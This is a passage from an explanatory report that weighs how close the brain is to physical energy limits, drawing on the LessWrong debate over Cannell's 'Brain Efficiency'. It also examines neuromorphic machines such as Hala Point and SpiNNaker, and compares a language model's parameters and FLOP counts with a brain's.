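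According to Powell, the brain's power hardly changes between sleep and intense concentration, so the contestant's brain would have used almost all of the 180 watt-hours even at rest. A server draws much more power when it is working. Counting only the extra energy that the task requires would make the brain look far more efficient, while counting the contestant's whole body would raise the total to about 1,200 watt-hours.

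Neither figure includes training, for the model or the contestant, or accounts for wrong answers. Google's figure also leaves out the energy used by the user's brain, which is about 1.7 watt-hours if the user takes five minutes to write a prompt and read the answer. That is seven times as much as the median prompt uses.

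## The dispute over Cannell's claim that the brain is near its physical limits

*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a long post on LessWrong, compares the brain with the best computer that physics allows, a standard that doesn't change when somebody builds a better server. Jacob Cannell, who doubted that one gaming card could match a brain, argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be if it ran on 10 watts, had to shed its own heat and had one lifetime of experience to learn from.

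Cannell later used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. A gap that large would leave room for perhaps two decades of hardware improvement after machines matched people, and AI systems doing the engineering might make those improvements much faster. If Cannell is right, conventional hardware will already be close to its own limits by the time it matches the brain.

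### From the energy of a bit to the energy of a brain

Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. At that minimum, thermal noise puts the bit in the wrong state almost half the time, so Cannell says a usable machine has to use more energy. By his figures, a switch that uses 0.1 eV fails about 1% of the time, and one that uses 1 eV almost never fails.

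He applies this to wires by modelling a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies a bit from its neighbour, erasing the bit it held before. Sending a bit one millimetre therefore takes a million erasures, which at 1 eV each is roughly 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules). Low voltages and heavy error correction might reduce that to 10 femtojoules. Wires in real chips use energy in this range, which Cannell takes as strong support for his model.

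His estimate implies about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites in the brain. If the average stretch carries 10 bits per second, the wiring needs

10 bits per second × 10^18 nanometres × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt.

Cannell assumes that each spike arriving at a synapse triggers something like an 8-bit multiplication. An analog device represents a number by an amount of charge, here about 100,000 ions. He estimates that at the brain's low voltage each ion goes the wrong way at least 6% of the time, so the total varies by about 75 ions between operations. His formula gives slightly more than 8 bits of precision for a signal of 100,000 ions with that much noise. At 0.1 eV per ion, one operation takes 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. The 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second that he attributes to the brain would then take 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

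Wires and synapses together would need one to three watts, and the brain uses about ten. Cannell concludes that a brain of this size is within about a factor of ten of the limit. He also works backward from ten watts, which would power about 6 × 10^15 of these operations per second, and uses this kind of reasoning to dismiss the highest estimates in Carlsmith's report.

The synapse figure depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each bit less cuts the number of ions by a factor of four. At 5 bits, close to what Bartol and colleagues measured, an operation would take about 1,600 ions, and all the brain's synapses would need only 2.5 to 25 milliwatts. Cannell defends his choice by arguing that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, even if they can run on fewer, and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. The number of ions that cross the membrane at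 a typical synapse also matches his prediction.

Cannell thinks that the brain's radius is probably about ten times larger than its parts require. Shrinking it tenfold would shorten the wires, but the synapses would use as much energy as before, and the heat would have to leave through a surface a hundred times smaller. A faster brain would also produce more heat. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, a millionth of a chip's clock rate, and a brain that ran a million times faster would use 10 megawatts. A brain limited to 10 watts can have either a small, fast memory or an enormous, slow one, and Cannell thinks the enormous memory suits a learner better. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits of compressed sensory data in a lifetime, and that 2 × 10^14 synapses can store about the same amount, assuming 5 bits per synapse instead of 8.

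### The price of a wire

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by the analysis but could not judge whether it was correct, so in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) he promised to reward entries that moved the debate forward, whichever side they took.

Steven Byrnes had a long exchange with Cannell there about wires, then set out his view in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023). He argues that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the Sun every year with almost no energy lost. Chips use a lot of energy to move bits because an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and engineers put the same voltage on the wires. A wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Since the energy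 lost grows with the square of the voltage, chips lose about 500,000 times more energy in their wires than a readable signal requires.

Byrnes's explanation also predicts losses close to those of real chips, so the match that impressed Cannell does not favour the tile model. Engineers have proposed ways to close the gap, such as tiny voltage converters next to each transistor or mechanical switches that work at low voltage. Some have worked in the laboratory, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

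Byrnes and Cannell also disagreed about whether a wire has tiles. Byrnes argued that when a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage of the whole wire rises together, so neighbouring stretches never hold different values and none has to erase anything. Cannell replied that every stretch picks up noise and has to clear it.

Another participant, Ege Erdil, suggested looking for a real cable that carries data for less than Cannell's minimum, although he doubted that it would work. A participant called spxtr then did the calculation for a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces. If a transmitter puts in 1 watt, 0.094 watts reach the far end and 0.906 turn into heat. By Shannon's theory the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second, so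 the loss is

0.906 watts / (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 millimetres) = 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre.

That is 0.06 femtojoules, more than 150 times below the low end of Cannell's range. The calculation assumes perfect coding and leaves out the equipment at either end, and Cannell answered that he had meant the dense wiring inside chips. Even so, the calculation shows that a metal wire does not have to use a fixed minimum amount of energy for every nanometre a signal travels.

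An axon may have to spend energy all along its length, because it renews the spike by letting ions through the membrane, and the cell must then pump them back. According to Cannell, Ralph Merkle estimated that this takes about 5 femtojoules per millimetre in an insulated axon, not far from the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gives for low-voltage wires. Cannell's model could therefore be roughly right about how much energy brains use to send signals and still be wrong about how much machines need.

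### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil objected to the word "thermodynamic". He accepts that a machine needs plenty of energy to hold a bit reliably, but says it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only 0.02 eV per bit has to turn into heat. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits, or 0.32 eV, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's 10,000 eV. No existing machine comes near 0.32 eV.

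Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy in every bit, as brains do. He conceded that he should always have said so. He doubts that reversible computers, which would recover the energy, will ever be practical at room temperature. He may be right, but the claim is then much weaker, because it rests on an engineering difficulty that a new invention could remove rather than on the second law of thermodynamics.

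One commenter in Gietelink Oldenziel's prize thread argued, without a calculation, that the claim was implausible. The commenter noted that each spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the synapse must take up again, and lets thousands of ions into the next cell, which has to pump them out. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same. His answer holds only if the brain needs each synapse to do all of this.

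### Whether thinking needs the operations

Another commenter argued that simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but the gas, like Carlsmith's hurricane, isn't performing those operations. In the same way, modeling the brain's synapses may take 10^15 multiplications per second, but thinking may not require that many. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in an artificial network with little effect on what it does, and the commenter expected that much of the brain could be removed too. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* parodied Cannell's method as asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain.

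Cannell treats how well the brain uses its synaptic operations as a question about software. He thinks the brain can do about 10^15 of them per second either way, just as a wasteful program doesn't lower a chip's rating. But the question still matters, because if some program could do the same thinking with a thousandth of the operations, a machine whose parts were no more energy-efficient than synapses would need only a thousandth of the synaptic energy.

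Cannell does offer some evidence about the brain's software. Trained image networks share features with the visual cortex, which suggests to him that evolution and engineers arrived at the same good solution. People recognise things in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one brain area to the next. He infers that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps.

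However, a computation done in few steps can need a great many operations. A commenter gave the example of a programmer who has to calculate a sine in two clock ticks and can only do it by storing a giant table of answers. With 200 ticks, the program needs almost no memory. If there is a way to recognise a picture that takes a thousand sequential steps but much less total work, a chip is fast enough to use it, while neurons are too slow.

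The contest attracted more than a hundred technical comments. Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money himself. The award did not settle who was right, because Gietelink Oldenziel was judging contributions to the debate and described himself as a layman. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but by the end he was much more sceptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

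### What evolution had to work with

Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve brains, which is a reason to expect them to be good. One commenter in the prize thread agreed but argued that engineers could do far better, because they can escape constraints that evolution could not. Most of these constraints make the brain efficient in one respect but wasteful in another.

The fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second, and many carry them at only 0.5 to 10. Signals in a metal wire travel at about 250 million metres per second. At one metre per second, a spike takes a tenth of a second to cross ten centimetres. Slow signals favour short connections and few steps, but they also make the brain use huge numbers of neurons in parallel where a faster machine could reuse one circuit.

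Lennie calculated that the brain's limited energy holds neurons to an average of around one spike per second or fewer. Cannell notes that each spike carries more information when spikes are rare, but the low rate also leaves most of the hardware idle. A neuron that can fire a thousand times per second but fires once uses a thousandth of its capacity. An engineer with cheap electricity and expensive chips would keep the hardware busier.

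Every part of a brain has to grow from living cells, using materials the animal can eat, and the brain has to keep working while it grows. Cells spend energy on staying alive as well as on signalling, and they can't use the rare elements and high-energy processes that go into a chip. The great advantage of growth is that it produces dense three-dimensional wiring and puts memory and computing in the same synapse.

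Learning in the brain is local, meaning that a synapse can change only in response to signals that reach it. This saves energy because the brain doesn't have to move weights around. But it makes learning from experience less efficient, because a brain can't copy weights from one patch of cortex to another, or to another person's brain.

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which favours small cells and thin, tightly packed wiring. Thin axons carry signals more slowly, so saving space makes the brain slower. Cannell doubts that the birth canal stopped brains from growing. Elephants and whales have much more room, yet a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in a person, and an elephant has only about 6 billion.

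### Measurements on both sides

In *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy than Computation in the Human Cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert found that communication, which covers spikes and the release of neurotransmitter, takes about 3.5 watts. Computation, meaning what a neuron does with its inputs before it fires, takes about 0.1 watts. This supports Cannell's view that moving signals is the main use of energy in a large brain, although he expected wires and synapses to use similar amounts.

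Levy and Calvert estimated that a neuron's computation is about 10^8 times less efficient than the physical limit. Cannell's factor of about ten comes from counting an 8-bit multiplication at every synapse, while Levy and Calvert assess the computation of the neuron as a whole. This difference in what counts as useful work explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

Studies of wiring length find smaller departures from the optimum. Christopher Cherniak's *Component Placement Optimization in the Brain* (1994) compared the layout of 11 clusters of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with all 39,916,800 possible arrangements and found that the real one needs the least wire. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths* (2006), Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag found that rearranging the worm's individual neurons could cut its wiring by 48%, and that rearranging the areas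 of a macaque's cortex could save 32%. The long connections that use the extra wire let signals reach their destination in fewer steps. Both inefficiencies are well within the factor of ten that Cannell allows.

Birds show that cells can do better than the mammalian brain. In *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured energy use in pigeons and reported the result in *Avian Neurons Consume Three Times Less Glucose than Mammalian Neurons* (2022). But a bird's neuron may do less than a mammal's, so these figures do not directly give computation per joule.

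Arithmetic shows by far the largest gap in energy use between brains and computers. In Carlsmith's example, a mental multiplication that takes five minutes uses 6,000 joules of brain energy, about 4 × 10^14 times what the KAIROS supercomputer needs for an operation on two 64-bit numbers. Cannell concedes in a footnote that the case for the brain's inefficiency at such tasks is "quite strong". He limits his claim to tasks that mattered during evolution, such as seeing.

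### Efficient per what

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains with birds, which fly a long way per calorie. Aeroplanes use more energy, but fuel is cheap, and a passenger who wants to get from New York to London quickly does not care about calories. A claim that a bird or a brain is efficient therefore has to specify what it achieves and which resources it uses.

Cannell's physical argument is about joules per synaptic operation. By that measure, the brain may well be within a factor of ten or a hundred of what conventional hardware can do, provided that each synapse really performs something like an 8-bit multiplication. The gap is much larger if reversible machines turn out to be practical or if 5 bits are enough.

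Nobody knows how efficiently the brain turns operations into thinking, because nobody knows how few operations thinking needs. Carlsmith's minimum FLOP/s for matching the brain depends on this kind of efficiency and would stay the same if synapses used a thousand times more energy.

The brain's energy efficiency, measured in joules per task, ranges from very poor at multiplication to possibly excellent at vision. It also varies between people. One commenter in the prize thread thought some scientists are at least 100 times more productive than others on the same 20 watts. Cannell has rejected the idea that John von Neumann's brain was orders of magnitude more productive than other people's. But if even a tenfold difference is real, neither the energy supply nor the physics of synapses explains it.

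Evolution did not select directly for any of these. It favoured animals that left more descendants, and a brain that thinks better helps with that only if the food or safety it brings in outweighs the resources it uses. Cannell notes that intelligence requires a long childhood, and that people who have children sooner often outcompete those who wait. A brain could be close to ideal for a forager with a limited food supply and a short life, and still be a poor guide to how much computation an engineer would need to produce the same thoughts.

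## Neuromorphic machines with brain-like neuron counts

A synapse both stores a connection's strength and uses it, so the brain spends no energy fetching weights from elsewhere. Neuromorphic chips are designed to achieve the same saving in silicon. They contain many small units that hold their own memory and act only when signals arrive. Engineers have built machines with more than a billion artificial neurons from these chips, and the makers compare these machines with the brains of owls, monkeys and people.

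### How the chips work

An ordinary processor has to fetch each weight from separate memory, which is why the gaming graphics card would run so far below its rating. Oliver Rhodes, a neuromorphic researcher at the University of Manchester, says in Scallan's interview *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (2026) that his field's machines copy two features of the brain. They keep information close to the circuits that use it, and they put processors to sleep until a spike arrives.

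Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small processors called neuro-cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When a neuron has output to send, its core passes a message to the cores that hold the receiving neurons. Those cores read the weights from their own memory and update their neurons. A neuron with no output to send causes no messages or arithmetic.

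A neuromorphic chip can handle far fewer weights by processing only the existing connections of active neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons could each connect to 1,000 others. A program that processes every possible connection handles a million weights at each step. If only a tenth of the connections exist and a tenth of the neurons are active, the neuromorphic chip handles 100 × 100 = 10,000.

Loihi 2 has no central clock driving all its cores in lockstep, but the cores share time steps. Each core works at its own pace, then waits for the slowest one before the next step begins. Biological neurons don't wait for each other in this way. Loihi 2 is also digital, so it lacks the efficient addition that analog currents provide. Engineers can copy its 8-bit weights to another chip, so it is not mortal in Hinton's sense.

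### The large machines

Intel (2024) built Hala Point from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. The neuron count is the machine's capacity, since each of its 140,544 cores has room for 8,192 neurons. Intel says the machine can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second and compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, but adds that it is "not intended for neuroscience modeling". Sandia planned to use it for research on brain-scale computing and problems in device physics and computer science. According to Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, laboratories had shown the advantages over conventional computers "at a smaller scale".

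SpiNNaker, at Manchester, simulates neurons in software on more than a million low-power ARM processors, the type found in mobile phones. The University of Manchester's *Modelling the Human Brain* (2023) describes chips with up to 18 of these cores, along with local and shared memory. In its best-known result, SpiNNaker simulated one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and 285 million synapses. The university reports that the results were equivalent to those of a conventional supercomputer. The first version of the simulation ran 20 times slower than real time. According to slides by SpiNNaker's designer, Steve Furber (2019), later improvements brought it to real time and cut a ten-hour run to seven and a half minutes.

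Furber has also equated the million-core machine with 1% of a human brain, or ten mice. But the cortex simulation ran about 27 neurons on each of its 2,901 cores. At that density, a million cores would hold 27 million neurons, less than half a mouse brain. Each simulated neuron had about 3,700 synapses, so the cores did far more work per neuron than they would in a sparsely connected network, and the machine can hold fewer neurons as a result.

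Manchester designed the successor chip, SpiNNaker2, with engineers in Dresden. Sandia National Laboratories received a system of 1,152 of these chips in early 2025, with capacity for 175 million neurons. SpiNNcloud (2025), the company that sells it, announced in June that the system was running. Sandia Lab News compares it to "the brain power of a small mammal" and describes the chips as 18 times more efficient than graphics chips. That ratio means little without a specified task, because the efficiency of graphics chips varies enormously between tasks. According to The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*, the company expects the next generation to be 78 times more efficient.

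Zhejiang University in China has built two large machines. Darwin Mouse, from 2020, had over 100 million neurons. Darwin Monkey, unveiled in August 2025, has 960 chips and over two billion neurons, and typically draws about 2,000 watts. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that it has over 100 billion synapses. The university says the neuron count approaches that of a macaque, though a macaque has about six billion.

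Darwin Monkey's makers say it runs a language model, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. They also say it simulates the brains of a worm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque "at different neuron scales". The university published no test scores with these claims. Models still can't reproduce even the worm's full behaviour, so "simulating a brain" here can only mean running a network modelled on one.

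### A machine that "rivals" the brain

In a December 2023 announcement, *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer*, Western Sydney University described its DeepSouth project as the first supercomputer able to simulate networks at the scale of the human brain. The university planned for 228 trillion synaptic operations per second and said this rivalled estimates of the brain's own rate. A synaptic operation is the update a machine performs when one spike arrives at one synapse.

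The design uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), commercially available chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, so researchers can change the neuron model or learning rule without waiting years for a new chip. The university aimed to have DeepSouth running by April 2024. No measurements from a finished machine seem to have followed, and the announcement gives no figure for its power. André van Schaik, who announced it, led the Western Sydney centre until 2024 and now directs its counterpart in Manchester, according to the University of Manchester.

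The standard estimate of the brain's rate multiplies synapses by firing rates and gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, so 228 trillion is 23 times the low end and less than a quarter of the high end. A machine anywhere in that range could be said to "rival" the brain. The announcement also repeats the claim that the brain performs an exaflop on 20 watts. An exaflop is about 4,400 times 228 trillion, so the two claims are consistent only if one synaptic operation equals about 4,400 FLOP, a conversion the university does not mention.

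By the standard applied to DeepSouth, Hala Point also rivals a human brain, since its 380 trillion synaptic operations per second are well above DeepSouth's figure. Intel instead counted neurons and compared it to an owl's brain. The two comparisons differ because Hala Point has few synapses and uses them very often. At its top speed, each of its 128 billion synapses handles about 3,000 operations per second, whereas a synapse in the brain receives a spike perhaps once every one to ten seconds.

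The table compares the machines' capacities with SpiNNaker's cortex model and the human brain. It includes an FPGA machine at UC San Diego that any researcher can use for free.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |
| UC San Diego's machine | 163 million | 40 billion | 245 |
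| SpiNNaker's cortex model | 77,169 | 285 million | 3,700 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Storing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would draw up to two megawatts, or 100,000 times a brain's power, though they would draw less if most of the network were silent. Hala Point solves the gaming graphics card's memory traffic problem, because it can read its memory at 16 petabytes per second, 160 times the rate that a network with 10^14 events per second requires. It still has the card's storage problem, though less severely, because it keeps every weight beside a processor, so adding memory means adding processors too.

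Matching the brain's synapse count as well would still not reproduce a person's abilities. DeepSouth, as announced, is hardware for running networks, and someone has to supply the connections and their strengths. The Fudan network had as many neurons as a human brain but could not process an image.

### What a synaptic operation costs

Synaptic operations per second are a peak rating, like FLOP/s. Hala Point uses about 7 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules) per operation, based on 2,600 watts and 380 trillion operations per second. The same calculation for a brain running on 20 watts gives between 0.02 and 2 picojoules per spike through a synapse. If one Loihi 2 operation is equivalent to one synaptic event, the brain is between 3 and 340 times more energy-efficient.

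Intel also advertises that Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion (2 × 10^16) operations per second on conventional neural networks, at more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server reaches about 2.5 trillion per watt at the same precision. According to a footnote, Intel got its result by running a network on random noise, with nine in ten connections removed and a tenth of the neurons active at a time.

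In such a network, only about one operation in a hundred needs to be performed. The advertised 2 × 10^16 is more than fifty times Hala Point's limit of 380 trillion, but a hundredth of it is 200 trillion, which is within the limit. The advertised figure therefore appears to include the operations that the machine skipped. Counting only those it performed gives 0.15 trillion per watt, or about 7 picojoules each, the same as before.

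Skipping unnecessary operations saves energy, but how much depends on how many can be skipped. At its peak, the DGX B200 uses about 0.8 picojoules to multiply by one weight and add the result. Hala Point uses nearly nine times as much, so it uses less energy overall only if it skips at least eight of every nine operations. But the DGX B200 rarely reaches its peak. If it has to fetch each weight for a single use, it uses about 220 picojoules per weight, and Hala Point is about thirty times more efficient even when it skips nothing.

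A realistic simulation of brain tissue falls further short of the ratings. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) describes a simulation of the same square millimetre of cortex on one ordinary FPGA, running about 1.2 times faster than real time. Its developers believe it is the most energy-efficient simulation of that circuit, but it uses 25 nanojoules per event, more than 3,000 times Hala Point's 7 picojoules. Events are rare in such a network, and the chip has to keep updating its neurons between them, which raises the energy per event. If each synapse receives about three spikes per second, the chip draws roughly 25 watts, slightly more than a human brain, to simulate about a millionth as many neurons.

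### Sensors and optimisation

The strongest claims for neuromorphic chips concern small tasks with continuous input, such as processing data from an event camera. Each pixel in an event camera responds on its own, and only when the light reaching it changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. A neuromorphic chip can process each change as it arrives and stay nearly idle in between. Riaz notes that event cameras already track objects and debris in space, where power is scarce. The Australian company BrainChip sells a processor for cameras and sensors of this kind.

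A graphics chip is poorly suited to this work. With a single camera, it has to either wait for inputs to accumulate, which delays the response, or run well below capacity. Hala Point doesn't need to group inputs, which Intel counts among its main advantages.

Optimisation means finding the best of many possible arrangements, such as a timetable without clashes. A network can represent each choice with a neuron and connect the neurons so that those for conflicting choices suppress each other. It then settles towards an arrangement with few conflicts. Most neurons fall silent as it settles, which suits event-driven hardware.

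Intel says its Loihi systems can run trained AI models and solve optimisation problems with 100 times less energy than conventional general-purpose processors, at up to 50 times the speed. It cites two papers about Loihi, one on video and audio processing and the other a survey of results, but doesn't tie the figures to a particular problem or rival chip. Abreu and colleagues expect "potentially more modest gains" over chips designed to run neural networks on low power, which are more likely to compete with Loihi in a camera or a phone.

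### A language model on Loihi 2

In a more detailed comparison, Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model whose design suits Loihi 2 to run on that chip. Most language models compare each new word with all the earlier ones, so the work per word grows with the length of the text. This model instead carries forward a fixed-size summary. Its main weights can take only three values (a positive number, its negative, or zero), so additions replace matrix multiplications, and the chip can skip the 35% of weights that are zero.

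The team put one of the model's 24 blocks on each of 24 chips and measured the energy per token. They compared this with the energy per token of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small graphics chip for devices such as robots, and the H100, a data-centre chip. All the systems handled one text at a time.

| System and model | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
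| Loihi 2, adapted model (370 million parameters) | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Llama-style model (400 million) | 719 at best | 6.8 at best |
| Jetson, Qwen model (500 million) | 785 at best | 4.4 at best |
| H100, adapted model | about 10,000 | 6.1 for 500 tokens, 0.9 for 16,000 |

Loihi 2 generated 41.5 tokens per second, almost three times as many as the Jetson, and used a little over half as much energy per token. It used about 1/25 as much energy as the H100 to generate text. But the H100 used less energy to read long texts, and Loihi 2 used four times as much to read 16,000 tokens. The H100 can process many tokens together when reading, which lets it reuse its weights, but when generating text it must finish each token before starting the next. The experiment did not test grouping requests from many users during generation, as a data centre can.

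The comparison with the Jetson is less favourable to Loihi 2 than the totals suggest. The Jetson ran its models at 16 bits and could probably have saved energy by using shorter numbers. Qwen used more energy but also scored higher, averaging 51.1% on six standard tests against 39.6% for the adapted model. The team had not yet put the adapted model's first and last layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back, on the Loihi 2 chips, and expected them to need seven more chips.

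The experiment also shows how much efficiency a neuromorphic system can lose as it grows. From measurements on a single chip, the team had estimated that writing would take 59 millijoules per token, but the 24-chip system used 405, almost seven times as much. Only one chip works at a time while the model writes, and the other 23 draw power while idle. If a token takes about 200 million synaptic operations, the system used roughly 2,000 picojoules per operation while writing and 19 while reading, when all the chips were busy. Hala Point's rating implies 7 picojoules per operation.

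The advantage over conventional chips therefore holds when inputs arrive one at a time, most of the network is inactive and the network fits on few chips. It shrinks or disappears in dense calculations on many inputs at once, which is how companies run large AI models in data centres. Riaz expects neuromorphic hardware to work alongside graphics chips rather than replace them, and TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* makes a similar prediction for data centres.

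### Missing algorithms

Supporters of neuromorphic hardware can reply that results so far are modest because researchers haven't yet found the right algorithms. Modern AI was developed on graphics chips, so researchers favoured methods that rely on dense matrix multiplication. Rhodes says that keeping memory next to the processors limits which algorithms a machine can run, and that part of his field's work is finding ones that fit. He adds that the brain's algorithm and hardware evolved together. On this view, a program written for graphics chips is a poor test of a neuromorphic machine.

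Abreu and colleagues got their savings by choosing a model that fits the chip, which gives the reply some support. Slow simulation may also have held back the search for better algorithms. Van Schaik argues that graphics chips are too slow and power-hungry for brain-like networks at scale, and that this hampers research into how brains compute. At its fastest, the Fudan network would need 65 years to simulate a child's first year of experience. A machine that ran such a network in real time would let researchers test ideas about learning that they can't test now.

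The reply explains why the evidence is weak but adds no evidence of its own. Rhodes himself says that people understand too little about the brain to use it simply as a blueprint. A graphics chip can run any algorithm that a neuromorphic chip can, though perhaps slowly, so a much better brain-like method should show some promise in small experiments on ordinary hardware. The lack of such results may mean that nobody has looked in the right way, or that no such method exists.

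If somebody found the algorithms, and engineers cut the energy of a synaptic operation to the brain's level, they would have shown that silicon can perform brain-like operations with little energy, but not how many operations a task needs. A chip that used 0.02 picojoules per operation could perform 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, but the best program for writing software might need a thousandth of that rate or a hundred times more.

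## Counting a language model's parameters and operations against a brain's

Language models on ordinary graphics chips already do some of the tasks that Carlsmith wanted a machine to match, such as writing code from a description. Anyone who knows a model's size can work out how much arithmetic it performs, so people compare the models directly with a brain. They usually find that a model has far fewer connections than a brain and needs far fewer FLOP/s, but both results depend on how they count.

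Companies keep the sizes of most leading models secret, so the comparison needs a model whose size is public. The French company Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives 49 billion active parameters. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the 52 billion figure includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

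### The simplest count

The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which is about 100 to 1,000 times the model's number of parameters.

Most of those parameters belong to 128 groups called experts. The model sends each token through four of them, plus one that every token uses, and skips the rest. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the count is

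49 × 10^9 parameters × 2 FLOP = about 10^11 FLOP per token.

At 10 tokens per second, the model needs 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain.

It is also about 1% of the rating of the RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes had in mind. Fetching 49 billion one-byte weights ten times a second would use only half of the card's memory bandwidth. Storage is the obstacle, since the whole model would fill 44 cards at one byte per parameter.

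### Changing one choice at a time

The factor of a thousand comes from several choices that others could reasonably make differently. Each row of the table changes one of these choices. The attention and language rows depend on made-up inputs.

| Choice | Model, FLOP/s | Brain, FLOP/s | Brain divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simplest count | 10^12 | 10^15 | 1,000 |
| One token every 20 seconds | 5 × 10^9 | 10^15 | 200,000 |
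| 100 hidden tokens for each visible one | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Attention over a million earlier tokens | 10^13 | 10^15 | 100 |
| All parameters, active or not | 2 × 10^13 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 1,000 copies at once | 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Only the brain's language areas, at 5% | 10^12 | 5 × 10^13 | 50 |
| 10^14 synapses at 0.7 spikes per second | 10^12 | 7 × 10^13 | 70 |

Ten tokens per second is faster than speech, which is about three. Someone who takes a working day to write a 1,000-word article produces a token about every 20 seconds. At that rate, the model needs 200,000 times less computation than a brain, which is hard to take seriously because the writer spends most of the day thinking, rereading and deleting.

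Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high settings for how much. If it writes 100 hidden tokens for each visible one, it has to produce about 1,000 tokens per second to answer at the original speed of about 10 visible tokens per second.

Counting computation per task avoids having to choose a speed. Mistral reports that its model scores about the same as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task. The models it compares all use millions of tokens per task. Five million tokens at 10^11 FLOP each come to 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A programmer who spent an hour on the task would use 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at the common brain figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, about seven times as much. The model's true total is probably lower, because a coding agent reads the same files and notes repeatedly, and the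 computer can save the results of the first reading. Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for this repeated text.

The count of two FLOP per parameter also leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each of which represents a token with 4,000 numbers. In each layer, comparing two tokens takes 4,000 multiplications and 4,000 additions, and blending the earlier token's content into the new one takes the same number. Over 60 layers, this adds up to about 10^6 FLOP for every earlier token. With 100,000 earlier tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as all the active weights. With a million, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, it would take ten times as much, although designers can avoid much of this by having the model compare each new token with only some of the earlier ones.

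A data centre runs the same weights for many users at once. A thousand conversations at 10 tokens per second each take 10^15 FLOP/s, but each user gets only a thousandth of that. The total can be compared with one brain only if all the running copies of the model work on the same problem, for example when a program makes a thousand attempts and keeps the best one.

The model's active parameters are a better comparison for the brain's total than all 1.05 trillion of its parameters. The brain's total includes every synapse, but the standard multiplication counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. The experts that the model skips are like synapses that receive no spike.

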